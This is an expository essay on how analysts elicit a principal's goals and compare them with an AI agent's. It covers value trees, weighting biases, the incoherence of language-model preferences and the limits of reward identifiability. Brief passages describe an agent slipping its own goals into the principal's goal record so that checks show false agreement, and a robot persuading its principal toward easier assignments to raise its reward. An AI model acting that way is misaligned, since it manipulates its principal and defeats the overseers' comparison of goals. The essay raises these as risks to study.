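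Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 complete games, with every activation available, and then replayed levels with chosen activations changed. No one can record a principal's brain this completely, or return the person to an earlier state of mind, change one detail and see what they do instead.

The principal's goals must therefore come from another method, such as an interview or a set of choices, and the analyst loses the advantage of using one method for both parties. If a principal says in an interview that saving time matters, the analyst may find no number for time inside a delivery robot that plans as the Sokoban network does. The robot may still take the quickest route on nearly every trip, because the mismatch comes from comparing what the principal said with how the robot works internally.

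The analyst could instead use the mechanism to find situations where the robot would choose oddly, such as a street plan on which it completes a slower route first. The principal could then say which route they would want and why.

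## The case for writing down people's goals with them

An analyst can ask a principal the reason for an odd choice, which a log of behaviour does not contain. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of people who want to learn more. Some want knowledge only because it may bring a pay rise, and others enjoy having it. Both might sign up for the same course, so even a close observer could miss the difference. An agent acting for them needs to know their reason, because a pay rise without the course would satisfy only the first group.

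Supporters of this approach want to draw out people's goals in conversation and record them in an explicit structure that the person can read and correct. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that documents, messages and past actions are evidence of what someone has done, whereas a goal concerns what they want to happen next. An observer can also mistake people's errors for preferences. A conversation can also cover situations that have never come up.

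### Hierarchies in psychology

William Powers proposed in 1973 that behaviour works like a stack of thermostats. Each level compares what the person perceives with a target and acts to close the gap. Higher levels do this by setting targets for the level below. For example, someone who wants to be a considerate neighbour aims for a quiet evening, and therefore for a low volume on the radio. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed this picture in 1998, placing concrete actions at the bottom and ideas about what kind of person to be near the top.

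Goal systems theory, developed by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, treats goals as a network in which several means can serve one goal and a means to one goal can harm another. A principal who wants parcels to arrive by noon could have the robot drive faster or set off earlier, but driving faster may frighten pedestrians. If the analyst writes down only "drive faster", a robot that sets off earlier will seem to diverge from its principal, although it serves the same goal with less risk of frightening pedestrians.

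### Building a value tree

Decision analysts write such structures down as a value tree, or objectives hierarchy, using a procedure based largely on the theory Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) divides the work into four steps: list the objectives, choose a measure for each, decide how much each level of that measure is worth, and weight the measures against one another.

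The analyst begins by asking about hopes and worries. Suppose the delivery robot's principal says it should avoid the school gate. The analyst asks why that matters, and the principal says the pavement there is crowded at home time. The analyst asks again, and the principal says the robot might knock a child over. The principal has no further reason for wanting to prevent that, so the analyst puts "nobody gets hurt" at the top of the tree. The analyst then works downwards by asking how the principal would achieve it. The answers might include lower speeds, wider gaps and deliveries outside school hours, which would make avoiding the school gate one of several means to the same goal.

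Injuries are too rare to score on every trip, so the analyst might measure the distance kept from people instead. But Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people tend to give a stand-in measure more weight than they would give the goal it stands for.

Next, the analyst converts each measure to a value between 0 and 1. Extra distance may be worth a lot when the robot is close to someone and almost nothing when the robot is across the street. An option's total value is again a weighted sum, this time with weights that add up to 1.

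*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) explains that a measure's weight reflects the importance of moving from its worst level to its best. A statement about importance has no clear meaning without that range. A job seeker may sincerely say that salary matters most and still turn down a job that pays slightly more but is worse in other ways.

Swing weighting, a common method, asks the principal about the full range of each score. The principal imagines a route with the worst scores found among routes A, B and C, which are 1 for time, 0 for battery and 0 for distance. The analyst asks which score the principal would raise to its best level first. With weights of 1, 1 and 3 per point, raising distance from 0 to 3 is worth 9, so it gets a rating of 100. Raising time from 1 to 4 is worth 3 and gets 33, and raising battery from 0 to 2 is worth 2 and gets 22. Dividing each rating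 by the total gives weights of about 0.64 for distance, 0.21 for time and 0.14 for battery.

Route D, which scores 5 for time, widens the range. The swing in time is now worth 4, so it should get 44 points. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found in experiments that people adjust their weights too little when a range changes. If the principal leaves time at 33 points, the analyst will calculate a weight of 0.75 per point instead of 1. A robot with the principal's weights will then appear to give time a third more weight than the principal does.

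The number people start from also affects the weights. Pöyhönen describes people who give 10 points to the least important of four measures and then score the others 20, 40 and 70. If they start by giving 100 to the most important, the same people may score the others 90, 80 and 70. The order is identical, but the top measure has half the total weight in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. Pöyhönen concludes that people's numbers mostly express a ranking, which is a problem for anyone who wants to subtract one party's weights from another's.

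### Goals that people forget

Bond and colleagues tested whether people can list their own objectives. In their first study, 62 MBA students wrote down every objective relevant to choosing a business school. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 and marked those that matched something they had written. They ticked 13.6 items on average, but had written down only 6.0 of these. Many of the omissions were important, and 71 per cent of the students had missed at least one of their own top five objectives.

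The students might have rated their own ideas more highly out of pride, so in a second study executive MBA students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This made the result stronger, as 35 per cent had not thought of the objective they ranked first.

More time to think did not solve the problem. In the third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to consider their objectives, with a reminder partway through. They still thought of fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. On an importance scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had thought of at 7.4 on average and the ones they had missed at 6.8.

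One possible objection is that people tick whatever a list offers. The researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the final ratings, and it scored only 2.9. This suggests that the students rated carefully, but it is weaker evidence that they ticked carefully, because the objective was not on the master list.

Keeney found a similar pattern outside the laboratory while helping the disc drive maker Seagate set up a software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and their own ambitions, and sent each a list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had mentioned only 14. When Keeney presented the combined structure, the managers agreed that it represented the company's objectives. This is weaker evidence than the student studies,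 because agreeing to a list in a group is easier than picking out one's own goals in private. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether forgotten objectives lead to worse decisions.

If a principal leaves out a goal, comparing their stated goals with a robot's can give the wrong result. Suppose the principal dislikes noise at night but forgets to mention it. A robot that detours around bedrooms will appear to have a goal of its own, while one that drives noisily past them at midnight will pass the check.

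*Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) experimented with several prompts to help people list their objectives. People listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of categories. Challenging them to do better had the same effect if they were also warned that important objectives were missing. Showing people sample objectives helped less.

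### Splitting a branch

How the analyst divides the tree also affects the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight trees that had the same three objectives but between three and six measures. People gave significantly more weight to the parts with more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from judgements of whole options.

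*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little. Suppose the delivery principal divides 100 points among the scores according to how much one extra point on each score is worth. The correct answer is 20 for time, 20 for battery and 60 for distance from people, but the principal moves only halfway there from equal shares. The analyst could keep distance as one item, split it into distance from children, other pedestrians and cyclists, or divide it further.

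| Parts of "distance from people" | Points for distance | Points for time | Distance weight if time is 1 | Route the weights favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 1.75 | D |
| 2 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 2.44 | D |
| 3 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 3.00 | B |
| 6 | 67.5 | 16.3 | 4.15 | B |

The principal really prefers B, but Robot 2 takes D. With one or two parts, the analyst would conclude that the two agree about the best route. With three, the analyst would find the divergence, but the weight would be right only because two errors happened to cancel.

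Weighting the tree one level at a time prevents splitting distance from changing its total weight, but in this example the total stays at 46.7, which is wrong. In this method, the principal first divides 100 points among time, battery and distance, then divides distance's share among its parts, and the analyst multiplies the weights down each branch. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also suggest having people rank the objectives before judging the ratios between them, to counter the tendency to give objectives equal weights.

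Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the splitting studies' conclusions about individuals come from the averages of large groups, which tend towards equal weights anyway. When Pöyhönen looked at individuals, splitting did change their weights, but it lowered some and raised others. An analyst with a single principal therefore can't apply a standard correction. Pöyhönen suggests asking again with the tree divided differently and discussing any discrepancy with the person, which is slow but hard to improve on.

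### Framing in human feedback

Developers who train language models on human feedback mostly collect ratings rather than interview people. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether these ratings always express preferences. In one of the two datasets they studied, one person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, someone rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 and the other 0.

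Such extremes were unusual. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and in 281 cases one person rated both requests in a pair. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8 per cent of these cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent. Three pairs are a small sample, and raters who knew nothing about reactors may not have realised that the two requests were equivalent.

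Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency is not random noise. However, part of the gap could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

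Consistency checks also miss differences in how people understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. An interviewer who asked why an answer was helpful would soon discover the difference, but interviews have framing effects of their own. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most analysts think weighting partly constructs a person's values, and some philosophers doubt that a settled preference exists beforehand.

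### Goals as programs

Weights and trees are poor at expressing rules about the order of events. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) uses a richer notation, programs that take a record of someone's behaviour and return a score. The researchers used these programs to represent single-player games that people had invented, each with a way to keep score. The delivery principal's program might award a point for each parcel unless the robot has come within two metres of a child since the previous delivery. A weighted sum of time, battery and average distance could not express that condition.

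The programs in *GRACE* also return scores, but a language model infers those programs from demonstrations. Here the person states the goal first, and an analyst could run the resulting program on the robot's logs to see which trips the principal would score lower. This is easier for games, because the inventor of a game decides what counts and the scoring rule is complete once it is written. But a principal's first rule about children may leave out cyclists, for the reasons Bond and colleagues found.

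### A lasting record of goals

Molinaro and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a "goal layer", a lasting record of people's goals that AI systems would consult whenever they did a task. For example, someone preparing for a meeting needs a different summary of a report than someone drafting a proposal. They report no experiment testing the goal layer.

Each entry answers seven questions about a goal: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links the goal to the broader goals it serves, and "how" links it to the steps below it. Decision analysts ask these same two questions, and the entry records the answers. Entries also record whether someone is still pursuing the goal, how it has changed, and whether the person stated it or an AI system suggested it. Molinaro and colleagues want AI systems to propose goals and people to revise and endorse them, partly because people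 forget objectives. They warn that such a record could also help employers monitor their staff.

The label showing who proposed each entry may be the most valuable part of the record for comparing goals. If the agent being examined helps write the principal's record, it can introduce its own goals, and the comparison will then show agreement. An analyst could guard against this by comparing the agent only with goals that the principal stated unprompted, but would lose those the principal remembered only when prompted. Unlike every value tree, the record also doesn't show how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, because none of the seven questions asks about this.

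### Inferring what a person left unsaid

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can fill such gaps. They describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot immediately empties the customer's current account, which leads to overdraft fees. It achieves the goal the customer stated but not the one they had in mind.

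The test used 500 artificial planning problems in five areas, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each, a simulated person had several goals but had told the robot only some of them. The person also had false beliefs about the starting situation, so their plan would not work. A language model received the plan, the stated goals, the real starting situation and the one the person imagined, and had to list all the person's goals. None of the models asked a question without being prompted.

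In a second round, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model, which knew the goals, answered for the person. The table shows two models' results before and after the questions, using one of the two wordings tried. A list counted as correct only if it had every goal and no extra ones.

| Area | Gemma: unstated goals found | Gemma: lists correct | Qwen: unstated goals found | Qwen: lists correct |
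|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 33% → 66% | 13% → 42% | 44% → 47% | 19% → 27% |
| Making snacks | 49% → 55% | 20% → 18% | 52% → 48% | 24% → 13% |
| Delivering packages | 37% → 52% | 31% → 32% | 66% → 57% | 39% → 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 48% → 60% | 22% → 21% | 75% → 70% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellites | 30% → 37% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 51% | 12% → 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma find more unstated goals in every area, but Qwen usually did worse after asking. The simulated person partly explains these results, because it sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information. Both are small open models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do.

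The researchers chose the unstated goals at random, so the task is unlike ordinary life. Most people would rather avoid overdraft fees, and a model could predict that without being told. Such predictions would probably raise scores on realistic tasks, but they would be least reliable for a principal with unusual goals.

Asking questions also led the models to add goals that the person did not have. Qwen added such goals in 11 per cent of its answers before asking questions and 36 per cent afterwards, and Gemma's share rose from 17 to 33 per cent. If an analyst put such a goal in the principal's record, an agent that rightly ignored it would appear to diverge.

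## The case that there is no single hierarchy to extract

Some critics believe that every extraction method can attribute goals to a person or a model that never had them, because it requires a ranking even where none exists. An analyst might then find differences that exist only because of this requirement.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as the basic facts about what someone wants. A preference records only that one option is better than another, but people usually have reasons for thinking so, such as that a remark is honest or a film is funny. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then works out, where possible, how those standards trade off in this situation, and finally chooses.

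The second stage produces a preference ordering, and two parties can reach the same ordering by different standards. The delivery principal might rank route B first because it is far from people, and a robot might rank it first because its quiet streets have smooth surfaces. Their orderings will match until a route opens along a smooth street full of children, which the robot would rank high and the principal would rank low.

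### Options that nobody has ranked

Sometimes the second stage fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither country without considering them equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap. A small improvement to one option distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone who thought the countries exactly equal would choose whichever one offered an extra ten dollars a month, but someone with a gap would still prefer neither.

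Suppose the delivery principal refuses to say how to trade off distance from people, time and battery against one another. One route then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The principal therefore ranks only one of the six pairs among the four routes, placing D (5, 2, 1) above A (4, 2, 0). Both robots agree with that ranking, as would any robot that gives all three scores a positive weight. If an analyst insists on a ranking for each of the other five pairs, the principal will give one, and the analyst may find a divergence about something the principal has not decided.

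A robot with a complete ordering can still cause trouble, because it will keep settling these open questions the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people towards particular careers before they have formed a preference.

Analysts cannot assume that a capable agent must have a complete ordering. A traditional argument that it must is that others can exploit an agent without one. Suppose a robot has this principal's ordering and its assigned route is D. It might agree to swap D for B, since it ranks neither above the other, and then B for A for the same reason. It would end up with A, which it ranks below D. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the robot can avoid this by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already turned down. It would then keep B.

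### Different standards for different roles

People also want different things in different roles. The delivery principal may care most about speed as a shopkeeper and most about distance from children as a parent at the school gate, and neither ordering is a mistake. The ratings developers use to train models are similarly limited. Someone who rates how well a reply follows instructions is judging it by that standard, not reporting what they want overall.

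Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an agent should meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, instead of matching one person's preferences. A robot that matched its principal's preference ordering perfectly could still fail those standards, for example by forcing pedestrians off the pavement when the principal does not mind. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration for another. They object to using a single ordering for everything a general-purpose assistant might do.

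### Changing the question

Language models provide some evidence of another kind for sceptics, because their apparent preferences can change with how a researcher asks. The exchange rates between lives in *Utility Engineering* came from questions that required a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about lives in the same 11 countries using two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again valued lives in some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

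This supports the suspicion that a large exchange rate can come from a model that barely distinguishes the groups. But the forced choices may still matter, because an agent with one ambulance and emergencies in two countries cannot answer "No preference". If it were indifferent, it would favour neither country in the long run, but GPT-4o did favour some countries over others. "No preference" is also the answer most developers would want a model to give, so it may reflect the model's training more than how it would act.

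Khan and colleagues also changed details that should not matter, such as whether the answer options for a survey question ran from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or the reverse. The resulting shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in people's answers to the same questions.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how allowing neutral answers affects the match between the values 24 models state and those they act on. The models first chose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then decided what to do in dilemmas where values conflicted. When models could answer the first questions neutrally, they did so 48.2 to 100 per cent of the time, and their remaining answers were more informative. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between stated values and those it acted on rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.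 When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so these last correlations are based on the few choices that remained.

The priorities a model expresses also vary with the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes, either as a bare question or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings. The model may have been guessing what suits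 a school essay, and the study cannot distinguish this from a change in the model's own priorities. But an agent at work always has some task, so its principal would face the effect either way.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether improving an outcome ever makes a model less likely to choose it, which should never happen. They used 100 outcomes, each in seven versions from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, models met the condition in only 59.5 per cent of cases, ranging from 10.1 per cent for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the failures, because models picked the better of two versions about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. One small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure,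 although a model that ignored the improvements and always gave the same answer would pass.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers 200 dollars for one room and 260 for another. If both rooms cost 150 dollars, its estimate of how much more the second could cost before the person stopped preferring it should be 60 dollars. Between 41.7 and 87.5 per cent of such checks failed, depending on the model. For hotels, even the best-fitting single set of values differed from the models' answers by 18.9 to 44.9 per cent of the price, though the differences were much smaller for flights and apartments. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is mainly a warning against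 letting a model stand in for the principal. People are inconsistent about prices too, and the study did not test whether they are more consistent than the models.

### One noisy ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether random mistakes around a single ranking are enough to explain models' inconsistent choices. Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine), the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording of the questions and the order and labels of the options.

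The robot picked B over C 73 times in 100, and C over A just as often. If one ranking lies behind these choices, and noise affects every item alike, B should beat A at least 73 times in 100, whatever the distribution of the noise. In this test, a result of 60 is a shortfall of 13 points. Small samples produce some shortfalls by chance, so the researchers fitted a single ranking to each model's answers, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with the average in the model's real answers.

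The real answers fell further short than the simulated ones for every model and task, even within a single combination of wording and order. The typical difference ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to about 9 points (OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine).

The test is imperfect because noise may affect some items more than others. Under Thurstone's model, for example, if the worth of B varies widely between occasions, B may beat A less often than C beats A, even though B has the highest average worth. A single ranking with uneven noise could therefore explain some of the shortfalls, but not a full cycle. The researchers also found full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

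### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

In the thirteenth century, Ramon Llull argued in his writing on church elections that voters with consistent rankings can produce an inconsistent result. Condorcet later formalised the paradox. Suppose a robot has three rankings of the routes and draws one at random before each choice.

| Ranking drawn | B or C? | C or A? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | B | C | B |
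| C, A, B | C | C | A |
| A, B, C | B | A | A |
| Usual choice | B | C | A |

Suppose a robot chooses among three options using one of three rankings, each a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Each ranking is consistent, but two times out of three the robot takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no single ranking describes its choices.

The researchers suggest that language models may resemble this robot, because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Their mixture model allows up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. For each question, the chooser draws ranking *k* with probability π_k, and then picks *x* over *y* with probability

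α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(s_k(x) − s_k(y)))),

where s_k gives the scores in that ranking and α_k is the chance of tossing a coin instead of using them. The researchers included the coin because models sometimes respond to a hard dilemma by announcing that they will pick at random.

To summarise the result, they calculate an effective number of rankings,

exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k),

which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. On the Moral Machine, people's choices split into three rankings with weights of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, which gives about 2.6.

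| Chooser | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |

The most common human ranking protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second roughly reverses this, protecting law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. The human figure of 2.57 rankings comes from data pooled across many people, so it doesn't show that any one person has that many. DeepSeek-R1's figure of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed, and their method became less reliable in tests on artificial data that contained five rankings.

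A mixture usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But Gemma 4 31B has an effective number of 1.00 on the Moral Machine, and its answers there still fell about 3 points further short than one noisy ranking would predict. Something other than a mixture must be responsible for that gap, such as mistakes that are correlated across questions.

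Several rankings need not mean several sets of values, either. City populations are a matter of fact, but DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, really the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers call this structured confusion. An extra ranking in an agent's choices between outcomes could likewise come from an unstable belief about what those outcomes involve.

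### The same average from different rankings

An average can hide these differences. Suppose one robot has only the principal's ranking, B, C, A, but tosses a coin in 80 per cent of its choices. It takes the higher-ranked route 60 per cent of the time. A second robot follows B, C, A in 60 per cent of its choices and the reverse ranking in the rest, so it also takes the route that the principal ranks higher 60 per cent of the time.

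The two robots have the same win rate for every pair of routes, so they have the same aggregate ranking. But in 40 per cent of its choices, the second robot pursues the opposite of what the principal wants. An analyst who sees each answer in isolation can't tell the robots apart, and the mixture model can describe either. If the second robot keeps the same ranking for a whole day, however, asking several questions in one day would reveal the difference, because its answers would all follow one ranking or all follow the other.

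The researchers found the same kind of mismatch between real models. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar aggregate rankings on the Moral Machine, although some of their component rankings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar aggregate rankings, although some of their component rankings agreed.

### Replies to the sceptics

Evidence is mixed on whether the problem will shrink as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models. Mahajan and colleagues later found that more capable models acted more consistently with their stated values (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but only when the first questions allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas did not. In the later study of deployment settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least.

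Reasoning may help more than model size. In the test with improving outcomes, reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, the middle model's from 54.1 to 74.3 per cent, and the largest model's from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning, and it raised the scores of five but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

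Defenders can also point out that the broad order of a model's preferences is much steadier than its exchange rates. Trhlik and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 between models' rankings of all 50 outcomes in different settings. An analyst could therefore still expect to notice an agent that preferred nuclear war to a small debt, but would find it much harder to establish that an agent values one good twice as highly as its principal does.

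The strongest reply is that a mixture or an incomplete ordering is still a structure that analysts can compare with another. For example, Gemma 4 31B's single Moral Machine ranking correlates at 0.68 with the most common human ranking and conflicts with the second most common. A principal who holds the minority view would learn more from these two comparisons than from the model's agreement with the average person.

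Incomplete orderings allow useful comparisons too. Suppose the delivery principal gives time and battery weights of 1 and can say only that the weight on distance should be between 2 and 3. This is enough to rank every pair of routes except B and D. Robot 2's choice of D would then be consistent with the principal's weights, but Robot 1's preference for A over C would still be a divergence.

Analysts could also compare goals separately for each role or setting, which would answer much of the sceptics' case. But this could miss a preference for one setting over another. Suppose a robot has the right weights on both quiet days and busy days, and tries to maximize its total reward across all days. If it earns more on quiet days, it has a reason to persuade its principal to send it out only then. An analyst who compared its goals with the principal's for each kind of day would find no divergence.

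Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this risk in assistants that might persuade users to give them easier instructions. They propose agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences, which rank outcomes within each setting but not across settings. Such an agent would have no reason to steer its principal from one setting to another, although they acknowledge that it is unclear how to build one at scale.

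## Does behaviour determine the goals behind it?

Even if the sceptics are wrong and an agent pursues a single reward function without ever making a mistake, an analyst who watched it in every possible situation still couldn't be sure what that function was. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether only one answer fits the data or several fit equally well. Some of the reward functions that fit are trivial, such as Ng and Russell's reward of zero, but others are much harder to dismiss.

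### Different rewards, same behaviour

A path runs from a start through a middle point to an end. Under one reward function, the first step earns nothing and the second earns 10. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the start. Under another reward function, the first step earns 7.2 and the second earns 2, so the path is still worth 7.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 9. The middle point is only a step towards the end under the first reward function, but reaching it looks like the main goal under the second.

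The second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping. The analyst picks any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each situation *s*, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to s′ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. In the example, the middle has a potential of 8, and the start and end have 0. The agent gains 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on arriving at the middle and loses 8 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so the two cancel. The same happens along any other route, so shaping changes the total for every policy by the same amount and gives the agent no reason to act differently. An analyst who inferred the first reward for a principal and the second for an agent would report a large divergence between two parties who behave identically.

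Another kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose a shortcut brings a delivery robot to a building's front door or back door with equal probability. One robot gets a reward of 4 at either door, and another gets 8 at the front and nothing at the back. Both expect 4 from the shortcut, so both prefer it to a road worth 3. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this S′-redistribution. It also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen. For example, if a coin is always in the same spot, behaviour can't show how much an agent would value reaching that spot and finding no coin.

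### What remains open when the analyst knows how the agent chooses

Skalse and Abate work out how much ambiguity remains when the analyst has unlimited data and the right rationality model (the assumption about how goals turn into choices). If the chooser always acts optimally, the analyst can learn which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank. This works only if the chooser takes every optimal action some of the time, because if it always picks the same one, the analyst can't tell that the others are equally good.

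If the chooser follows the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, the only remaining ambiguities in its reward are potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which affects how any two policies rank. The same is true of maximum causal entropy, a model in which the chooser maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

Mistakes therefore help the analyst, because a perfect robot that always takes route B never reveals whether it prefers A or C. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for agents still learning a task. If the analyst assumes only that their average loss eventually shrinks to zero, their behaviour reveals only the action they prefer in each situation. An analyst who assumes softmax errors can bound the error in the whole inferred reward function.

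These results hold only while conditions stay the same. Suppose the analyst infers a reward from someone with a discount factor of 0.9 and gives it to a robot with a factor of 0.5. The robot can follow the path or leave at the start for an immediate reward of 6. Under the original reward, the path is now worth 5, so the robot leaves. Under the shaped reward, the path is worth 7.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.2, so the robot follows it. Roadworks could also make the two delivery robots behave differently. If the shortcut led to the front door only one time in five, it would still be worth 4 to the first robot but only 1.6 to the second.

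Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the discount factor or in the probabilities of outcomes removes any guarantee that the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are similar under the new conditions. Some of them are then almost as far apart as a reward function and its exact opposite.

This is a worst case, and a small change produces it only when the rewards are extreme. If the discount factor falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, the original path is worth 8.9 and the shaped one 8.98, so the robot stays either way. A potential of −800 at the middle would make it leave, but the two steps would then have to earn −720 and 810. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method allows a prior that favours rewards close to zero, which would make such extreme rewards improbable. The analyst is then relying on the prior, because the behaviour fits both rewards equally well.

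Watching the chooser under different conditions also helps narrow down its goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough from one another, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if the analyst can't identify it completely. Bellot and colleagues deal with ambiguity about an agent's model of the world by working out which actions the agent might take under any model that fits, without trying to list them all.

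### When the rationality model is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an analyst who doesn't know how a person turns goals into actions. They describe the person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills and biases. The analyst sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the analyst's job as easy as possible by assuming the analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

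Any reward function still fits the observed policy, because some planner would turn it into that policy. Here are four explanations of why a delivery principal takes route B.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the route with the highest score | Weights of 1, 1 and 3 |
| Takes the route with the lowest score | Weights of −1, −1 and −3 |
| Ignores the reward and does what the principal does | Zero for everything |
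| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the principal does, 0 for anything else |

With the negative weights, routes A, B and C score −6, −11 and −9, so a planner that picks the lowest score takes B. When route D opens, it scores −10, so the planner still takes B. Adding more routes would not distinguish the first two explanations, because they predict the same choice in every situation. The difference matters when a competent robot adopts the reward, because with the negative weights it would choose A, which has the highest score but is the principal's least favourite route.

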